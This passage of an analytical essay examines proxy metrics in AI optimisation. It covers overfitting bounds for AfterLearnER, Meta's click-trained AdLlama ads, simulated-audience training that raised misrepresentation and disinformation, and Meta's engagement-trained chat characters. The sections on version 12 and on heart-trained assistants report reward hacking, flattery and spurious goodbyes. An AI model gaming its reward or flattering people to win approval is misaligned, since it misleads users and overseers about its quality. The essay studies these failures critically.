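Fifteen of the 16 set-ups beat the untuned agent. The exception, in terminator mode, did slightly worse after 10,880 trials. The average gains, which are a fairer guide than the best results, were 1.2% in terminator mode and 2.5% in normal mode. Videau and colleagues report no spread for these scores, so it's hard to tell how much of the 1.2% gain is luck. They had expected terminator mode to offer more room for improvement, because the agent had never trained for it.

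The validation scores did not reliably predict which set-up would do best on the test. The set-up with the lowest validation score in terminator mode (2.404) came fourth of 11 on the test (3.678). Its search method is designed to try values far from its current best guess, which lowers the average of recent trials.

The Doom experiments also needed far more feedback than the few dozen to a few hundred scores that Videau and colleagues advertise for their method. Each set-up used between 4,500 and 51,500 trials.

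### Depth estimation and code translation

MiDaS, a model that estimates depth from a single photograph, comes in three sizes. Videau and colleagues tuned six numbers in the small version, a multiplier and an offset for each colour channel of the input. The metric was how often the estimated depth was wrong by more than some factor, such as 1.25. Tuning on 300 images consistently reduced these errors on 500 new ones, and six runs of 50 trials were sometimes enough to beat the medium-sized model. Tuning for the loosest version of the metric, which counts only errors by a factor of more than about 1.95, also improved the stricter versions, which is some evidence that the improvement was real and not specific to one threshold.

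For code, AfterLearnER tuned 1,024 multipliers between the two halves of a model that translates programs between C++, Java and Python. One metric was the share of translations that gave the same outputs as the original program. The other was BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference version. Every search method tested improved on the untuned model.

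When the AfterLearnER researchers raised a limit on the number of test cases from 100 to 512, they found redundancies between the validation and test programs. Such redundancy can hide overfitting, because settings that suit the quirks of the validation programs will also do well on near-copies in the test set.

### What the overfitting bound covers

As before, let δ be the chance that one candidate's validation score is off by more than a tolerance ε. If a search runs for n steps and builds each step on the best of λ candidates, it has λⁿ possible final candidates, so the chance that its final score is off by more than ε is at most λⁿδ.

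Now split a total of N trials equally among k separate runs. Each run has N/(λk) steps, so it can end in λ^(N/(λk)) places. There are k runs to choose from at the end, which gives

risk ≤ k · λ^(N/(λk)) · δ

Splitting the budget reduces the exponent by a factor of k and costs only one extra factor of k in front. With 100 trials and 10 candidates per step, the difference is enormous:

| Runs (k) | Steps per run | Multiplier on δ | Risk of a gap above 5 points, with 2,000 examples |
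|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 5 | 200,000 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 2 | 500 | at most 4.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | at most 0.9% |

The last column depends on δ. For a metric that averages s independent right-or-wrong answers, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives δ ≤ 2e^(−2sε²), or about 0.00009 here. In the last row, no run builds on a winner, so the bound is the same as for 100 candidates fixed in advance.

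The formula assumes that each step discards the old winner, but many searches keep the best candidate so far and compare it with one new one. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Tuning without Peeking*, a follow-up on language models, that the multiplier for such a search roughly doubles with every trial. Most of the Doom set-ups used searches of this kind, with hundreds of trials per run, so the bound guarantees nothing there, and the evidence for those gains comes from the test games.

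In the follow-up, with 8,000 examples and a tolerance of four percentage points, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality allows only 34 trials, even at a risk of one half. Assuming that scores vary little between examples raises the limit to 88, but Labiad and colleagues ran 150 or 300 trials on the GSM8K mathematics problems, adjusting up to 266,240 numbers. After 300 trials, accuracy on test problems had risen from 80.0% to 83.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 1.3 and 1.7 points for two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. These gains are smaller than the four-point tolerance, so the test set is again much better evidence than the bound.

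Labiad and colleagues report that larger budgets eventually lead to overfitting. One Llama model's score rose from 77.3% to 78.7% after 750 trials, then fell to 77.8% after 1,200. But this was a single run with 1,319 test problems, so the 0.9-point drop could easily be chance.

Even where the bound is tight, it holds only for new examples from the same source as the validation set. If a delivery company tunes its assistant on last month's messages and the mix of customers then changes, the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't depend on whether the metric matches the goal, so it would be the same for a metric that rewarded unwarranted refunds as for one that rewarded correct decisions.

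### Overfitting and divergence from the goal

Overfitting and divergence from the goal need different remedies. An overfitted model does well on the validation set but worse on new examples, so a fresh test set will reveal the problem. A larger validation set makes overfitting less likely. A model that has diverged from the goal also does well on the fresh test set. More examples don't help because the metric has the same flaw on all of them, so somebody has to measure the goal in another way.

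Videau and colleagues say AfterLearnER uses the "actual, exact" error signal rather than the approximations that gradient training needs. Their metrics are probably closer to the goal than the training losses were, but most are still proxies.

The speech experiment aimed to improve sound quality, but the recogniser that guided the search also scored the test recordings, and the paper reports no listening test. Word error rate treats every word alike, so losing "not" counts the same as losing "the". It can also penalise perfect speech. In an example from *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a recogniser wrote "style" where the text had "stile", which sounds identical. Recognisers also make the opposite mistake, writing the expected word even though the synthetic voice got it wrong.

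*ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) compared speech recognisers with human listeners on four systems that disguise a speaker's voice. The system with the lowest word error rate (4.31%) was the least intelligible to listeners, at 70.4%, while the most intelligible, at 85.2%, had a higher error rate (5.90%). Listeners judged individual speech sounds, whereas the error rates came from a standard set of recordings, and this difference may explain some of the disagreement.

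Still, *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that intelligibility correlates closely with people's overall ratings of synthetic speech, especially for newer systems. AfterLearnER's lower error rate probably reflects slightly clearer speech, because a search over two constants with 16 trials had little scope to exploit the recogniser.

Much stronger optimisation had a different result. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) used GRPO to train a speech model for a low character error rate, the same kind of measure counted in letters. The model reached the lowest error rate of all the versions compared, but its pitch became monotonous and listeners found it unnatural. A shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation, since training used 1.6 million text prompts. The reward had no term for intonation. Adding a term for similarity to the speaker's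 voice made the error rate much worse, and the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

In the depth experiment, Videau and colleagues used the largest MiDaS model's estimates as the "true" depths so that others could reproduce the work. So when the tuned small model beat the medium-sized one, its estimates were closer to the large model's. If the large model misjudges mirrors, for example, a small model that makes the same mistake will score better than one that gets them right.

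Kills per death is the metric closest to the actual goal, if that goal is to win at Doom. A games studio that wanted opponents who are fun to play against would need a different metric.

Videau and colleagues checked one stand-in for human judgment against people's preferences, in an experiment with computer-generated pictures of cats. Someone rated 200 pictures as good or bad, and a simple model learned to predict those ratings from the random numbers used to generate each picture. A search then adjusted the numbers for new pictures so that the model would not predict a "bad" rating. Human raters, who didn't know which picture was which, compared 193 adjusted pictures with the originals and preferred the adjusted one 71% of the time.

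## Facebook ad text trained on click rates

In early 2024 Meta tested AdLlama, a language model it had trained to write Facebook ads that people would click on. Meta trained this 7-billion-parameter model on the behaviour of real people, whereas AfterLearnER's searches adjusted a few numbers and mostly took their scores from programs. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its training method, called reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

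AdLlama works inside Meta's tool for creating ads. An advertiser types some text, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

### From old ads to preference pairs

Click rates of different ads are hard to compare because they depend on the picture, the audience and the industry as well as the words. But many advertisers had already tried several texts with the same picture, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues paired versions that differed only in their main text and had at least 2,000 views each, and counted the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. This gave them about 7 million pairs without asking anyone which text they preferred.

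They trained a reward model on these pairs, using the same loss as for human comparisons. They also tried training a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge would get some pairs wrong, because some texts won by luck. For example, if two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each, the worse text will come out ahead about 36% of the time, so a perfect judge would be right on only about 64% of such pairs. The texts in a pair may also have reached slightly different people, because the testing tool optimised delivery during the test.

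Meta then tuned the language model with PPO and the usual KL penalty, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token in the text. The researchers added this length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. This probably happened because the reward model scored longer texts a little higher, and a language model can very easily increase length.

Despite the penalties, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, while the reward model's scores kept rising. When a proxy keeps improving while the intended outcome gets worse, researchers call it over-optimisation. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing among saved copies of the ad-writing model, using a small round of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data.

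### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States randomly received either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher in relative terms with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with about 3.1% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

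That estimate adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other characteristics. Dividing clicks by views gives 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, which is 13% higher. It is therefore fairly certain that AdLlama raised the click rate, but uncertain by how much.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8), though they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which seems right. But more variations also give the delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Better wording may therefore account for only part of the 6.7% increase from giving advertisers AdLlama.

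The test didn't measure purchases. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that return depends on sales and costs, and they report neither. An ad can get clicks by appealing to people who will never buy or by promising something the product doesn't do.

They also don't report measuring whether the ads were accurate or whether Facebook's users trusted ads less afterwards. Advertisers had to approve every text, which should catch some false claims, but they have less reason to object to a flattering exaggeration. Loss of trust could also take longer than ten weeks to appear. According to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines*, models that learn from winning headlines often overuse words like "shocking", which briefly raise engagement before readers learn to distrust them.

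### Why clicks and not purchases

Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view. They say they used clicks because purchases are sparse and therefore much noisier.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of clicks lead to a purchase. A text with 2,000 views and a click rate of 3.1% gets about 62 clicks and one purchase, so ranking pairs of such texts by purchases would be close to random. Testing the finished model would be harder too. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 6.7% relative improvement takes about 110,000 views per version for clicks and about 5.7 million for purchases.

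Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put the trade between closeness and noise into one formula:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation, across many experiments, between a change's true effect on the metric and its true effect on the goal. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the metric across experiments. Noise is the variance of the error in measuring an effect, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users. The quality is the correlation between the measured effect on the metric and the true effect on the goal.

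For example, say clicks have a ρ of 0.6 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5, while purchases have a ρ of 0.95 and a ratio of 8:

| Size of experiment | Quality of clicks | Quality of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 10 times as many users | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 100 times as many users | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The best metric for a product depends on the size of the experiment, with clicks better in the small one and purchases better in the large ones. A company that picked clicks when it was small should therefore reconsider as it grows.

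The formula takes ρ from past experiments, on the assumption that new ones will resemble them. Tripuraneni and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for ordinary product changes but, because of Goodhart's law, much less safe for a model trained to maximise clicks.

Some companies use a metric in between. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), from Pinterest, counts clicks that lead to visits longer than 30 seconds, which excludes people who leave at once. It also varies the weights with the advertiser's aim. In campaigns aimed at clicks, an ordinary click has a weight of 1.0 and a conversion has none. In campaigns aimed at conversions, an ordinary click has a weight of 0.1 and a conversion has a weight of 0.5.

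Baidu went further and trained an ad writer on predicted conversions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, report 9.19% more conversions per view than an older production model in a live test. But the closer metric caused trouble of its own when they trained on it without enough other rewards:

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions (%) | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
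| length and format only | 0.128 | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| plus predicted conversions | 0.450 | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| full system, with quality and diversity rewards | 0.203 | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Semantic quality covers relevance, correctness and compliance with advertising rules. Most of the apparent gain in conversions disappeared once the text also had to be accurate and varied. Some of the gain may not have been real, because another model predicted the conversions.

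### Training against simulated audiences

Does training for an audience's approval make a model less truthful? Meta's test has no data on this, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the effect in simulations. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for candidates for Congress, and social-media posts about news articles. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source material. The procedure was:

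1. The model writes two versions of a text from the same product description, biography or article.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays 20 audience members with different biographies. Each one comments on the two versions and picks a favourite.
3. The model trains on the version that the majority picked. In a second variant of the method, it also learns to predict the comments.
4. The trained model competes with the untrained one on 1,024 new items, and the larger GPT-4o checks the texts for problems.

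In the table, the first figure in each pair is for training on the winners alone, and the second is for training on both the winners and the comments. The gain is in percentage points above a 50% split with the untrained model.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
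| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 |
| | | Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| | | Populism | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
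| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3-point sales gain, deception rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, or about one extra pitch in 1,024. The version with the 14.0% rise had about three extra. GPT-4o, which checked the pitches for deception, was inconsistent by more than either increase, with rates between 1.76% and 2.54% in three runs on the untrained model. Qwen's deception rate rose more, but its sales barely increased.

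The election results are stronger. Disinformation rose by about a quarter, and populist language rose for both models under both methods. However, the "disinformation" check detects only numbers that aren't in the source, and a populist phrase such as "fight for the people" isn't necessarily false. On social media, Qwen's rate of invented numbers nearly tripled when it also learned from comments, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter.

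El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates still improved. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, and Llama's misrepresentation went from 2.44% to 3.58% when it learned from comments, the clearest sales result in the paper. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So even within the simulation, the harm depended on how the researchers described the audience.

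### From simulated audiences to real ones

There is some evidence that the gains carry over to people. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. (The reported p-value of 0.00016 is too optimistic, because it treats about 25 answers from the same person as independent.)

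The human test doesn't show that people reward deception. It covered 49 products, so at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading. Most of the preference for its pitches must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

No one in the test spent money, received the product or read other buyers' reviews, so the simulated customers couldn't find out that a watch case wasn't really silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm. Some of the simulated customers were also film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so it would be unwise to treat the percentages as forecasts for a real market.

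Better evidence about real audiences comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

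The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A large number of factual claims did seem to persuade people, and the methods that produced more claims tended to produce more wrong ones.

I think the two papers together show that optimising for approval can make a model less truthful, including with real people, but the effect varies a lot in size and can reverse. That is a good reason to check AdLlama's ads for false claims, but it is not evidence that they contained more of them.

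### Replacing clicks with a quality score

The shopping assistant at Alibaba's international shopping business suggests follow-up questions for customers to click on, such as a request for routers under a certain price. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not training these suggestions on click rates. A new assistant has too few clicks to train a reliable click predictor, whereas one earlier system had used more than 20 million interaction records. A suggestion can also attract clicks even if the assistant can't answer it or its premise is false. One of the paper's examples of a bad suggestion is "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" (about two US cents), which many people would presumably click on.

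Instead, a language model scores each suggestion on three things: whether the assistant can answer it, whether it fits the facts, and whether it adds anything to what the customer already asked. The reward multiplies the three scores:

r = r_answerable × r_factual × r_informative

Multiplying the scores makes it hard to trade one quality for another. If a suggestion scores 0 for factuality, its reward is 0 however informative it is. With an average, its reward could still be two-thirds.

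Sun and colleagues still used clicks in the first stage of training, when the model learned to imitate sets of suggestions in which a customer had clicked on at least one. They then used GRPO with the quality score. They also trained further on the conversations where the model's suggestions varied most in quality. On 500 test queries, the share for which every suggestion passed all three checks rose from 36.7% for the original model to 86.1%. A second language model did the checking, and it agreed with human annotators on 90.4% of a sample.

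In the live test, the new model increased chat interactions by 6.81%, the number of buyers by 6.24%, orders by 8.47% and the value of sales by 12.81%. The purchase figures, which Meta's test lacked, suggest that a quality score can serve the business as well as the customer. But Sun and colleagues give no sample size, duration or significance test. They also describe the comparison model only as another one trained with GRPO, and don't say that it was trained on clicks, so the test can't show whether quality is a better reward than clicks.

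## Meta's chat characters trained for engagement

On Meta's AI Studio, people can create AI characters and share them for others to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are there for company and entertainment, so a chat rarely has a correct answer. Meta judges the model behind them by engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how a team at Meta trained 15 versions of this model, starting from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025. (Meta has since halted teenagers' access to the characters, as Oreskovic reported in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (2026).)

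The training relies on the assumptions that the team's reward models predict engagement and that engagement is good for users. Nie and colleagues tested the first assumption but report no data on the second.

### Breadth and depth

The team measures engagement in two ways over a test period of seven days. For each person i and each day d, let Y_i,d be 1 if the person engaged with a character and 0 if not. Breadth is the average of this number over all days and all n people in the group:

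breadth = (1/n) Σ_i (average of Y_i,d over the days)

Let S_i be person i's total engagement over the period. Depth is the average total among people who engaged at all:

depth = Σ_i S_i / (number of people with S_i > 0)

Nie and colleagues don't specify which behaviour counts as engagement, but their appendix mentions average daily participation and total "sends", presumably messages. They report each result as a lift, the percentage difference between the group with the new version and the group with the current one.

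Depth can mislead by itself because it leaves out everyone who stopped chatting. Suppose, among 1,000 people, 50 keen users chat on five days and send 40 messages each, while 50 casual users chat on one day and send 10 each. Depth is 25 messages per user. If a new version makes half of the casual users stop chatting, depth rises 20%, to 30, even though total messages fall from 2,500 to 2,250. Breadth would fall by 8%, which is a good reason to report both measures.

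### One training cycle

Nie and colleagues write that engagement metrics are "inherently non-differentiable, making direct optimization impossible". This is too strong, since policy gradients and evolution strategies need only scores. The practical obstacle is that each score takes a week and describes a whole version of the model, not a single reply. The eight releases after the launch produced only eight such scores. The team therefore trained stand-ins that can score one reply at a time, in a cycle that it repeated every month or so:

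1. The team collects conversations with the current version, removes private and unsafe material, and picks a varied sample. No character may supply more than 3% of it.
2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate chats, they mildly challenge the characters to see whether they keep to their descriptions.
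3. Two reward models learn from the annotators' choices. One gives each reply its own score, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other reads both replies and picks the better one. Smaller models predict what users will do, such as give a thumbs-up or write again within 10 minutes.
4. For each sampled message, a model writes several replies. If the reply with the highest reward is above a threshold, it becomes an example for the new version to imitate. A short round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model, then fixes urgent problems of safety and style.
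5. Reinforcement learning raises the reward of the new version's own replies, with a KL penalty. The team began with a form of DPO that uses fresh replies and later switched to GRPO, which gave 1.52% more breadth in an A/B test.
6. The team checks candidates against benchmarks, safety tests and the reward models, then runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users on the new version and 10% on the current one.

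The cycle needs new annotations each time because the reward models lose accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to October 2024 agreed with annotators on 72% of the October comparisons but only 56% of the November ones. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, barely better than guessing. Reinforcement learning also worked better with recent conversations. Training the same model on chats with the latest version rather than earlier versions increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

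### Results of the eight releases

The win rate in this table is how often the new version's reply scored higher than the old version's on the reward model that scores each reply separately. "Internal traffic" means chats by Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
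| V9 | 1.73 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | 2.09 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.4 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | 4.47 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | 0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | 2.12 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | 0.41 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, and four of those (V10, V11, V13 and V14) did so by more than chance would explain. Nie and colleagues report that seven improved both. Seven did improve each metric, but V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth.

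These are still large gains for a mature product. If every lift had lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But a one-week test can't show whether a lift lasts, and some of it may come from novelty. Some of the gains also came from something other than the reward models. V9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, practically all of V9's lift.

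Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic has a correlation of about 0.5 with the lift in engagement breadth and only 0.1 with the lift in engagement depth. With eight data points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The reward models seem to have been good enough to steer training in a useful direction most of the time, but poor at predicting how much a version would gain.

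### The failure of version 12

V12, from November 2024, had the highest reward-model win rate of any release, with its replies scoring higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. With real users, however, breadth changed by 0.05%, indistinguishable from zero, and depth fell by 2.9%.

Before the test, the win rate on internal traffic had dropped to 43.7%, a warning sign that V12 was worse than the version it was meant to replace. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. The model had learned to suit the user conversations used to train the reward model, and the improvement didn't carry over to other chats.

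The team also used the reward model that compares two replies directly as a second check. This was supposed to make reward hacking harder, because the two reward models might not overrate the same replies. But the second model also preferred V12 in 66.8% of comparisons on user traffic. Both models were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably shared many blind spots.

Nie and colleagues also describe V12's use of emojis as aggressive, and say they changed the annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. The figures in their appendix don't fit this description very well, since emojis appear in 16.7% of V12's replies and 20.2% of V10's. However, the description and the figures may come from different sets of prompts.

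After V12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning. The cap on win rates limits how much better the model may score on the proxy, rather than how far the model moves, as a KL penalty does.

The evidence for setting the cap at 65% is weak. Nie and colleagues say that later versions kept to the cap, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest breadth lift of all. V11, which came before the cap, reached 66.5%. A strict cap would have blocked V12 along with two of the three most successful releases. The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the other versions much more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14, and at most 6 for any other version. But the team has seen only one failure, so any threshold is a guess.

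### Why the team didn't train directly on thumbs-up

Annotators are not users, so it may seem odd that the main reward came from their opinions of what is engaging. The team did train models to predict users' own behaviour. Two of these, which predicted thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the chat, largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning:

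- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final, concrete answer. The prediction therefore favours long answers over asking what the user wants.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The prediction therefore favours flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
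- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of chat, without judging the reply.
- The prediction depends too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two biases are more dangerous because they reward something the model can easily put into any reply. A bias that depends only on the earlier conversation adds the same amount to the score of every reply in a GRPO group, so subtracting the group's average cancels it out. This kind of bias mostly makes the prediction less informative. It could still do harm if a reply can make the chat resemble a type that gets more thumbs-up, for example by turning romantic.

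The team still used the two predictions, but only to help rank candidate replies for the next version to imitate. Choosing the best of several replies puts much less optimization pressure on the model than reinforcement learning, which can keep moving it in the same direction for many steps.

Removing a bias from the reward model may not keep it out of the chat model's replies. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the earlier turns of the training conversations, whose style the model copies and amplifies. They now clean those turns as well.

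This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. The reward model still had access to the words, and if it scored cheerful wording higher, emoji use may have increased along with it. Training on conversations without emojis would help separate the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Benchmarks and steerability

Training for engagement cost the model some of its other abilities, especially in the early versions. These are percentages of correct answers:

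| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |

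By V14, general knowledge had recovered completely and science had mostly recovered. One of the programming scores kept falling and ended 30 points below Llama's. Few people ask a chat character to write Python, so this probably didn't hurt the product. But the losses happened even though the team mixed Llama's original training data into the fine-tuning to prevent them.

Steerability, the ability to stay in character and follow the creator's instructions, improved a great deal after V2. In tests graded by a language model, V2 violated instructions in 26.6% of replies and V8 in 5.8%. The IFEval score rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7. But Llama scored 87.5% on IFEval, so the later versions were largely regaining an ability that V2 had lost. Nie and colleagues give no violation rate for Llama, so it is unclear whether the characters stay in role better than the original model would.

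They take these gains as a sign that engagement and following instructions need not conflict. That may be true, but the annotators also looked specifically for violations and rewrote the replies that contained them, so the gains don't show that training for engagement alone would have the same effect.

### Training the Meta AI assistant on love reactions

Another team at Meta did use predicted user reactions as a direct reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked on the Meta AI assistant, a general chatbot separate from the characters. Their metric was the love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one.

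Meta's researchers chose hearts because of their link with retention. A first-day heart rate that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who like the assistant may be more inclined both to give hearts and to come back.

A reward model learned to predict whether a reply would receive a heart by training on a million replies, 10% of which had received one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it ranked the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests.

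Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
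|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This range is probably too narrow, because one user may have written many of the prompts.

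The aggressive version said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish, it repeated "Bye!" turn after turn. Even the moderate version answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. This happened because users in the training data often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Nie and colleagues describe the same bias towards endings for thumbs-up.

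The goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. Their share of replies rose by about two percentage points, so if they received hearts twice as often as usual, they would have added only about 2% to the total number of hearts. The rest must have come from broader changes. Han and colleagues found that the tone became more cheerful and that both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

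Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. A difference of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe loss. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

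V12 and the aggressive assistant failed for different reasons. V12 scored well with the reward model but didn't raise engagement, so the reward model's scores no longer tracked the metric. The aggressive assistant did earn more hearts, roughly in proportion to the prediction, but hearts no longer tracked the goal. It would have won an A/B test on hearts alone. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading the replies.

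### Whether engagement is good for users

Nie and colleagues say that the characters support entertainment, social connection and well-being, but measured only engagement and reply quality. Other evidence suggests that engagement is a poor guide to well-being.

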